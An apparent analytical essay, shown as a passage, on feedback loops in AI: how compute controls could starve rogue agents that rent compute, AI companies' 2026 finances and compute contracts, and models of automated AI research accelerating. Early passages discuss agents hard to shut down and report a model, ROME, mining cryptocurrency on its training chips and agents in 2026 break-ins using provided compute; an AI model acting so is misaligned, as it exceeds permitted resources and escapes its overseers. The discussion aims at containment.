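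Sceptics reply that many capable chips are already in private hands, with no record of where they are. Some providers do not check their customers carefully, and one country with lax rules could undermine strict rules elsewhere. Sceptics also point out that governments have seldom eliminated insurgent groups or criminal hacker networks completely, despite great effort, and that an agent would not need superhuman abilities to be about as hard to eliminate.

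Part of this disagreement is about the goal. Sceptics doubt that governments could shut down every rogue agent, but they tend to accept that governments could keep most of the world's chips away from them. An agent's share might also shrink over time, because sellers would be more careful with newer chips. If AI companies were working at full speed, an agent with little compute would fall further and further behind them. It would be a greater concern if governments had told those companies to slow down because AI had become dangerous.

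A company has offices, employees and a known address, so it may be easier to stop than a scattered group of rogue agents. Some people argue that governments able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to restrict sales to such agents. Whether they are right depends mainly on how much harder the agents would be to stop, which is unknown because nobody has had to try.

Defenders can stop an agent's growth without blocking every purchase. In the renting loop, a 12% risk of total loss with each purchase of compute brings the average loop gain below 1, and so does a 14% increase in the price. For the buying loop, the risk would have to be 67%, or the price would have to triple. Controls on compute can therefore stop an agent with thin margins from growing even if most of its purchases go undetected, but they would do far less against an agent that earns three dollars for every one it spends.

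If the risk of detection rises with size, an agent may also have to stay small. For instance, if the risk starts at 1% a month and rises by one percentage point each time the operation doubles, the renting loop stops growing on average once the operation is about 47 times its original size.

A 12% risk would have the same effect at any other link, such as collecting payment for the work. Compute is the best place to intervene only if it has fewer alternatives than the other links or is cheaper to monitor. An actor can choose the seller least likely to report it, so careful checks by most sellers achieve little if the less careful sellers have enough chips for sale. The checks begin to work when the less careful sellers run short or raise their prices.

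Controls on buyers also have no effect on an agent that never buys compute. The model ROME mined cryptocurrency on chips meant for its own training, and the agents in both 2026 break-ins ran on compute that OpenAI provided for their tasks. Sellers had no unusual customer to notice, because the only customer was the developer. In such cases the developer is best placed to stop the agent, and can do so as soon as it understands what the agent is doing.

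## AI companies: from compute to revenue to more compute

AI companies run the same loop as agents that pay for their own compute, but on a much larger scale, and they also train the models they run. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the leading companies' compute has been growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. These rates don't show whether revenue paid for the extra compute, because investors may have funded it, so we would need the companies' accounts to find out.

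### Where a dollar of revenue goes

In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Auditors must check the full-year accounts in a US prospectus, but part-year figures are usually unaudited. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and spent $7.3 billion on compute, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute. The table shows where each dollar of that revenue went, based on figures and estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

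| Use of each dollar, first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute for paying customers | 15 cents |
| Compute for free users | up to 4 cents |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least 36 cents |
| Partner fees and marketing | 19 cents |
| Everything else, including staff | roughly 30 cents |
| Total | $1.04 |

The total is more than a dollar because Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 85%, up from 12% a year earlier. Most of the compute went into developing new models, including research that AI systems increasingly do themselves.

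Revenue was 14 times as high as in the first half of 2025. Spending on compute had grown 3.8-fold, and revenue per dollar of compute had grown 3.7-fold, from 50 cents to $1.82. Earning more per dollar of compute therefore contributed about as much to the growth as buying more compute did.

This conversion could get worse again. Anthropic had ordered its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so its costs stayed much the same when demand surged, and it says customers wanted more than it could supply. It warns that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts third-quarter compute spending at about $5 billion, which would raise revenue per dollar of compute to $3.40. But Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, and a drop in spending would be surprising for a company that was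 short of compute and adding capacity.

OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially, so its figures come from journalists' descriptions of investor documents. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) adds that this loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, but they make up only 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI also has to provide compute for the rest, and has begun showing them advertisements.

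Journalists had earlier estimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which usually means one month's sales multiplied by 12, at around $70 billion. In October, documents for investors put it at about $50 billion at the end of September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told CNBC the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships, to make comparison with Anthropic easier. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead reports that investors had applied a growth rate of 70% to an older figure of $40 billion. Counting a partner's share of a sale as revenue raises revenue and costs by the same amount, so the company looks bigger but its loss stays the same.

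### Does the loop pay for itself?

The table compares the two companies in the third quarter of 2026, with pay in shares included in both losses.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of spending | $0.43 | $0.97 |

The last row is a rough estimate of the loop gain. On this measure Anthropic nearly breaks even, while OpenAI gets back less than half of what it spends.

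The estimate understates how much revenue a growing company gets from its spending, because a model trained this quarter earns money only in later ones. If we divide third-quarter revenue by second-quarter spending, Anthropic's figure rises to about 1.6, and OpenAI's to at most 0.6. This comparison overstates the return, since the cost of serving customers in the spring doesn't help produce revenue in the summer. On either measure, OpenAI needed investors to keep the loop going.

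Training is better seen as a recurring cost of the loop than as an optional one, because customers can easily switch to a better model. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared less well with OpenAI's. If Anthropic paid only for serving customers, partner fees and marketing, it would get back almost $3 for every dollar it spent. But a company that stopped training would probably keep its high margin for a while and then lose the revenue.

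Anthropic's finances look better when measured by cash flow. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other property, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That left about $3.45 billion, despite the operating loss, partly because paying staff in shares uses no cash. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion of it. OpenAI's reported loss doesn't show how fast the company uses up cash, as 金融界 points out.

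Anthropic's existing business therefore comes close to paying for itself, but its expansion does not. Estimates of its agreed compute spending range from $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to $895.4 billion through 2045 (The Indian Express, *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*). The totals differ because some contracts are conditional, some have only a minimum or maximum price, and Anthropic signed others later. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered.

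In the first half of the year, compute cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue. To keep that share while paying $103 billion a year, it would need annual revenue of $187 billion, nearly three times its pace in the third quarter. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in that quarter, it would reach that level in about eight months. At 10% a quarter, it would take more than two and a half years.

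Most of these contracts bind Anthropic but not its customers, a mismatch that Kahn (2026) highlights in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. So far, though, customers who were already using Claude a year earlier have increased their spending about ninefold, even after subtracting those who left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

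### What a late start costs

Suppose a company buys hardware for 100 and, once it is running, earns 5 a month from it for 48 months, after all other costs. It spends everything it earns on more of the same hardware. These figures are invented. Money that arrives t months from now is worth e^(−rt) of its face value today if the company's money can grow at rate r in the meantime. The growth rate of the loop is the r at which the discounted earnings equal the cost:

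100 = Σₖ 5 × e^(−r(D + k)), for k = 1 to 48,

where D is the number of months before the hardware starts work.

| Hardware starts after | Growth per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4.3% | 16 months |
| 6 months | 3.2% | 22 months |
| 12 months | 2.6% | 27 months |
| 18 months | 2.2% | 32 months |
| 24 months | 1.9% | 37 months |

The hardware earns 240 in every case, so the loop gain is always 2.4, but each extra half-year of waiting adds about five months to the doubling time. Dividing ln 2.4 by the average wait for a payment gives a simpler estimate of the growth rate. If the hardware starts after six months, the average wait is 30.5 months and the estimate is 2.9% a month. This is a little too low because the company can reinvest the earliest earnings long before the last ones arrive.

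If hardware that starts running after 18 months costs 100, hardware that starts after six months is the better purchase at any price below 130. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys compute at short notice when demand exceeds its capacity, although short-notice compute usually costs more per unit.

Falling prices make waiting worse. Rents for the oldest chips in Sarı's rental index fall by about 2% a month. If what a chip can earn falls by 2% a month from the day it is ordered, the monthly growth rate of the company's money drops by two percentage points, to 1.2% with the six-month wait and 0.2% with the 18-month wait.

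When the company pays can matter as much as when the hardware is delivered. The table assumes that the company pays when it orders. If it instead pays 20 when it orders and the other 80 when the hardware starts running 18 months later, its money grows at 3.4% a month, slightly faster than if it paid everything up front and waited only six months. The supplier then has to finance the wait. Nscale, one of Anthropic's providers, bills Anthropic only as it delivers capacity and Anthropic accepts it.

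### Chips, buildings and power

The contracts in the prospectus give some idea of how long real companies wait for computing capacity. Anthropic began signing agreements with SpaceX for Nvidia chips in May 2026 and expects the full capacity in December, about seven months later. It expects its first chips from AMD in 2027 and has reserved a further $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Waits of six and 18 months are both realistic.

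Before a chip can earn money, it needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so ordering more processors doesn't help when memory is short. It also needs a building with cooling equipment, a connection to the grid and the permits for all of these. New chip factories would relieve only part of the shortage.

Many of these steps can happen at the same time, unlike the conversions in the earlier examples. If the chips take six months, the building 12 and the grid connection 18, the data centre opens after 18 months, not 36. Getting the chips three months sooner wouldn't help, and could hurt the company if it has to pay for them on delivery. Only a faster grid connection would bring the opening forward, and by six months at most, because the building still takes 12.

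At the chip stage, Anthropic can choose among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It runs its models on chips from all four and has built software to divide the work among them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). But all these chips need buildings, electricity and people to install them. Tom Brown, who is in charge of Anthropic's compute, told a G20 event in September that there was a "huge shortage of the power and labor" that AI required.

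The Indian Express describes how the company tries to get around this shortage:

- It works with former cryptocurrency miners, such as TeraWulf and Hut 8, which already have land and power.
- It buys cooling systems and other equipment itself, so that the operators of data centres can install them sooner.
- It has looked at converting old coal plants and factories into data centres.
- It considers sites with 200 megawatts of power, and sometimes as little as 50, with batteries and natural gas to supplement the supply.

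The smaller sites can open sooner, but the company needs many of them. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and wants to double that in 2027, according to two unnamed people with knowledge of its plans. Adding 3.5 gigawatts would take about 18 sites of 200 megawatts or 70 sites of 50 megawatts, each with its own permits and power supply.

Skilled workers can be just as scarce. In upstate New York, TeraWulf was competing for electricians with the builders of a football stadium, so TeraWulf and Anthropic asked the local union for the names of electricians from other areas, even though this would cost more. Designs can also cause delays. Fluidstack, another Anthropic partner, objected to some of Anthropic's plans because power fluctuations might damage equipment, and the two companies had to find a solution.

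Money alone may not shorten the wait for a grid connection. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but grid operators and regulators decide how to handle connection requests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. New rules could speed up connections but would not increase the electricity supply.

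80,000 Hours is more optimistic about the hardware link. It argues that doubling investment in chips has historically brought about five times as much computing power, because of innovation and economies of scale, so each pass around the loop should buy more compute per dollar than the last. That pattern held over several decades, when the industry had time to expand. Rents for the newest chips have risen over the past two years, perhaps partly because the chips perform better, but the rise also suggests that demand can exceed supply for long enough to affect a loop that doubles every year or two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also lists power and capital among the possible limits on compute growth.

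### Renting or owning

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies finance the buildings and chips, and many of them can borrow the money only because Anthropic has promised to pay.

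Suppose a company rents the hardware from the example for 4.50 a month, paid a month before it receives the 5 that the hardware earns. Its money grows at 10.5% a month, far faster than with any purchase in the table, as long as it can rent more on the same terms. But its margin is thin, like that of the earlier renting loop. If competition cuts the earnings from 5 to 4, the renter gets back only 89 cents per dollar spent, while the money of an owner who waited six months for delivery would still grow at 2.3% a month instead of 3.2%.

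A renter who can cancel would stop, but one who has signed for 48 months has to keep paying 4.50 for something that earns 4, much like an owner who has to repay a loan for the purchase price. According to Tully, Anthropic can't cancel 70% of its compute deals by value. The SpaceX contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, is an exception, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could also withdraw the chips when Anthropic most needs them.

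Power contracts can last much longer than the chips they supply. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, while its chip leases last about five. If hardware lasts 48 months, as in the example, a 20-year contract commits the company to finding a use for five generations of hardware.

Anthropic is now moving partway towards ownership. Tully reports that it has begun buying some of the chips and other equipment for data centres run by others, and that such equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's cost. In June 2026 the investment newsletter Augment Pulse described an arrangement between renting and owning, a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies such chips, would guarantee part of their resale value. The newsletter had no confirmation that the deal had closed.

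### Spending revenue before earning it

A company that relies on its own earnings has to save up before each large purchase. If it makes a profit of 10 a month, it needs ten months to afford hardware costing 100. An investor who provides the money today removes that ten-month wait, but the data centre still takes time to build.

Borrowing can also make a loop grow faster than its own growth rate. If hardware grows money at rate r, the interest rate is i, and the company borrows L dollars for each dollar of its own, then its own money grows at

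(1 + L) × r − L × i.

thezvi reports that some of Anthropic's debt trades at an interest rate of about 8.5% a year, or 0.7% a month. The table applies this rate to the hardware from the example and assumes that lenders keep renewing the loans.

| Hardware | No debt | $1 borrowed per $1 owned | $3 borrowed per $1 owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 5 a month, starts after 6 months | 3.2% | 5.7% | 10.7% |
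| Earns 5 a month, starts after 18 months | 2.2% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Earns 2.50 a month, starts after 6 months | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Earns 2 a month, starts after 6 months | −0.1% | −0.9% | −2.6% |

With $3 of debt for each dollar of its own, the company doubles its money in six and a half months instead of 22. If the hardware earns half as much as expected, borrowing slightly slows the company's growth. If earnings fall further, debt turns a small loss into a serious one. Lenders who expect such losses may refuse to renew the loans, and the company might then have to sell hardware when demand is weak.

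Shares have no such repayment date, but their price depends even more on investors' confidence. In November 2026 Anthropic went public and raised about $79.4 billion by selling new shares at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It therefore gave up roughly a twentieth of the company. The research firm New Constructs had estimated Anthropic's value at only $150 billion. At that valuation, raising the same amount would have meant giving up about half of the company.

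Anthropic also raised $26 billion in November from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, all of which supply it with chips or computing. In 2023, Amazon and Google had agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of it on their cloud services. Such deals let a company obtain compute partly in exchange for shares. They also concentrate risk, because the suppliers would lose both a customer and an investment if the company failed.

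Anthropic raised about $105 billion from these two share sales and had recently raised another $63 billion in debt. Together, that is almost 50 times the cash its business generated in the first half of the year. For now, its ability to expand depends much more on investors than on reinvested earnings.

OpenAI depends on them even more. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). The amount raised so far is about equal to its operating loss in a single quarter. In early October it had been discussing a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. The correction to its revenue became public during those talks, though this doesn't prove that it caused the lower valuation.

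Shares in Nvidia, Oracle, CoreWeave and other AI-related companies fell after journalists reported the correction, including Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI's sales had not changed, but investors had learned that sales were lower than they had thought. If suppliers find it harder to raise money after such news, they may build less, and an AI company could then receive its compute later even if its own finances were sound.

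Large commitments also make it more expensive to slow down for safety reasons. OpenAI withdrew the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model did not meet its safety standards, and Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such delays postpone revenue, but the companies still have to pay for most of their compute contracts. Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $8.6 billion a month. After the share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and said that the company's stronger finances would help. If Anthropic could use all the cash it held in June and everything it has raised since, it would have about $300 billion. Without any revenue, that would pay for the five deals for almost three years, but would not also cover its staff or its other contracts.

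## Automated AI research: three loops of different length

The loop from compute to revenue and back to compute needs customers, suppliers and usually investors. An AI company can also use its chips to run AI systems that look for better ways to build AI. The improved systems can then do more research on the same chips, without the company selling or buying anything. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

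### Software, chip technology and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and every other part of AI development except the chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories can produce more powerful chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

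| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | a million-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Each percentage is a very rough estimate of the chance that progress would keep speeding up if AI did all the work in that row's loop and the other loops weren't running. The estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The last column refers to effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

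The software loop has the shortest delay but is the least likely to accelerate. Forethought measures each loop by how many times its output doubles when its input doubles once. Progress speeds up if the number is above one. For software, the best estimate is 1.2, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the chance of acceleration is close to even. For chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The future figure will be lower because AI would double only the thinking that goes into research, not the laboratories, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits.

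The chip production loop starts at the threshold of one, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Any improvement in the robots' design therefore takes the loop above one. Raw materials may become harder to extract, though innovation has more than made up for that in the past.

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and at 90% for all three loops. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that the chance is higher with more loops because overall progress can draw on all of them at once. If the loops' prospects were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them could accelerate alone. The 90% estimate is lower, which implies that the same obstacles could hold back several loops.

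Forethought expects companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and AI developers know their own work best. By contrast, much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice at other companies. In one scenario it finds plausible, software progress is fast until effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, then slows, and the chip loops gradually take over years later.

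### Growth and acceleration

In the earlier loops, a gain above 1 meant that the stock grew. Acceleration is a stricter test because the growth rate has to rise. A savings account that pays 5% a year can grow indefinitely, but its growth rate stays at 5%.

Cunningham and colleagues set out this test for AI research. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little compute is needed to train a model of a given ability, so doubling efficiency halves the compute needed. They then ask how much faster, in percentage terms, new improvements come when efficiency rises by 1% and the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. If this elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates. If it is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

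They draw the research process as a network of arrows. Each arrow connects an input to an output, and its strength is the elasticity between them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 1.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI finds improvements 0.4% faster. Elasticities multiply along a loop, as gains do, so the loop from efficiency through capability to new improvements has a strength of 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

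Existing algorithms also directly affect the search for new ones. They can make it easier by giving researchers something to build on, or harder because the easy ideas have already been found. The strengths of parallel loops add, so if this direct loop has a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months in every case.

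| Total strength | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 48 months | 272 months |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 36 months | 146 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.1 | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |

The two loops can sustain acceleration together, though neither can alone. The same algorithmic improvement makes AI researchers more capable and gives them something to build on, so it contributes to both loops. The outcome therefore depends on both, whereas in the network where each dollar could be spent on only one route, it depended on the best loop.

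In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct loop has had a strength well below 1. Those industries still grew steadily because they kept adding researchers. Likewise, rapid progress in AI does not prove acceleration while companies are still adding staff and chips.

### An estimate for 2026

To estimate the strength of the loop through AI capability, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers and ask whether the result exceeds 1.

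One is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio already accounts for the direct loop. Both quantities have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

Another number is how much capability changes with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher, an elasticity of 6.5 if capability is defined as the exponential of the index. They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

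The remaining number, x, is the increase in research productivity from one extra ECI point. Nobody has measured x well, but the product 1 × 6.5 × x exceeds 1 if x is above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the product would exceed 1 if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, the loop has a strength of about 0.56 (ln 4 ÷ 16 × 6.5), a little over half of what acceleration requires. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over the same period.

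The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, some of which cover only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The table shows the result of their calculation for each estimate, with the other figures unchanged.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
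|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the estimate) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year, which would lower the return, so this doesn't show that AI research is accelerating by itself. But the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on a number that researchers can't yet measure to within a factor of several.

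The 9% figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold increase is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the recent rate may be higher. If the first ten points doubled productivity and the last six doubled it again, the gain over those six would be 12% per point.

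Forethought's higher estimate for software assumes that AI does all the research, so doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the whole research workforce. In 2026 people still did much of the work, and a better model improved only part of it. The two estimates are compatible, since the software loop could have been too weak in 2026 and still become strong enough after full automation.

### What AI companies measure

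AI companies publish several figures on how much AI contributes to their research, and Cunningham and colleagues have collected many of them. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also reports that its model Mythos Preview chose a better next step in a research project than the human researcher did in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

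The calculation requires an estimate of how much faster the whole research process becomes when a company replaces one model with a slightly better one, and none of these figures measures that. An engineer who merges eight times as much code doesn't make eight times as many discoveries, especially if the code has to wait for an experiment to finish. A better choice in 64% of cases could save a few hours or several months, depending on the decision.

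OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been 1% or less at the start, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI did not say how large it had become, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI had taken over its research.

That share could help fill the gap. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating a more capable model as a larger number of AI researchers, with each ECI point equivalent to between 15% and 30% more of them. The effect on total research effort also depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be about half if a point adds 30% more researchers, or the whole budget if it adds 15%. No company publishes the figure, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be much lower than the shares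 spent on staff and experiments.

More direct evidence comes from a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% increase in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made hardly any progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare these early improvements to apples within easy reach, which the agents picked quickly. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run, and newer models may make more progress.

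Outsiders are unlikely to observe the software loop, because it can run inside one company without a purchase or a sale. This is one reason *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes visibility into the automation of AI research its first priority. Building a chip factory, by contrast, takes years and involves many suppliers.

### When research fields help each other

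Adding the loops together works when they all improve the same thing, but software and chips are separate stocks, and progress in each can speed up work on the other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a general test for networks of stocks that interact in this way.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.4%, and that chips have the same effects in reverse. These links form a table:

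| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software research | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Pace of chip research | +0.4% | +0.7% |

If both stocks improve by 1%, both kinds of research speed up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. In a less symmetrical table, we would look for the mix of improvements that speeds up research in each field in proportion to that field's own improvement. The ratio of speed-up to improvement is then the table's dominant eigenvalue, and growth accelerates if it exceeds 1.

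Each field has to help the other. If chips did nothing for software research, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.7, however much software helped chip designers. When each field's own strength is below 1, the two can accelerate together only if the product of the links between them exceeds the product of their shortfalls from 1. Here the product of the links is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the product of the shortfalls is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the condition is met.

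A field close to the threshold needs very little help from another field. If software had a strength of 0.9 and chips 0.5, the product of the links between them would only have to exceed 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. It would be enough if each 1% improvement in software sped up chip research by 0.6% and each 1% improvement in chips sped up software research by 0.1%, since 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

The same arithmetic applies to companies that learn from each other. If the two rows of the table were two AI companies, each would have a strength of 0.7 on its own and 1.1 with the other's published methods. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that shared improvements can make a whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A company that examined only its own research could therefore miss the field's acceleration.

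Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues use the same method to add a loop in which revenue buys compute. If the loop through AI research has a strength of 0.56, as they estimate, the economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44. Output would then have to rise by at most about 7% per ECI point, if compute spending rose in proportion and chips didn't become more expensive. Little evidence exists on how much an extra point raises output. A company's own revenue is a poor guide, because part of it comes from customers won from competitors.

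In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that growth reached a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. The simulation assumes that AI has already fully automated software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Although 5% is a small share, full automation of software research is a demanding assumption, and the six years don't include the time needed to reach these levels of automation.

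### What delays do to a singularity

The eigenvalue shows whether growth will accelerate, but not how soon, because it does not account for delays. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the effect of the loop time, which Ord calls the generation time.

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, so every tiny advance immediately helps to produce the next. Suppose that efficiency starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, with time measured in units of the three months needed to train a model. In a continuous model, efficiency becomes infinite after three months. If improvements can be used only after a three-month delay, efficiency doubles in that time, then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and is above three million after fifteen months. Each step multiplies efficiency by more than the last, but efficiency is finite at every date.

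Ord proves that a singularity cannot happen if the delay is fixed, no matter how much each pass achieves. The delay has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many passes to fit into a finite time. He gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers that keep getting faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after about 47 months, and speed then doubles once a month.

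Ord thinks it highly unlikely that delays could get arbitrarily close to zero, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real singularity. A date such as "within six years" is better read as the latest time by which some limit missing from the model must take effect. Growth could still be enormous before then. Forethought's trillion-fold room for software improvement amounts to about 40 doublings, which would take ten years at one every three months, or a little over three years at one a month.

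Longer delays also affect which loop matters first. The chip technology loop may be stronger than the software loop, but its gains arrive many months later. Until then, software research can slow down, even if the two loops together would accelerate in the long run. Forethought expects AI to shorten the longer delays as well, for example by finding faster ways to build chip factories.

### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

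The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers need experiments as well as ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the company had ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips, many researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

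Economists call tasks that hold back everything else weak links. If AI did 80% of research work 100 times as fast and the other 20% took as long as before, research would be only 4.8 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed to 200 times would add only 2%. The elasticity in this example is 0.8 at the start but below 0.04 once AI is 100 times as fast, so a loop can pass the test for acceleration early on and fail it later. The economist Benjamin Jones, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, similarly argues that extra AI labour becomes less valuable in research as it outgrows human labour.

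How serious this is for AI depends on whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the price of compute relative to researchers. If compute's share of spending rises when it becomes cheaper, companies are using it to replace labour, whereas a falling share means they need the two together. Whitfill and Wu, in a paper with Cunningham and colleagues, describe the findings as inconclusive. Randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get would provide better evidence, but this is expensive.

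The supply of chips could also limit the value of the discoveries. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. If this pattern were extreme, each better algorithm would be useful only to a company with enough chips to exploit it, and capability would stop rising soon after the supply of chips did.

One reply is that companies found algorithms for large models because they were building ever larger models. A company with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible, but past data can't show how productive such a search would be.

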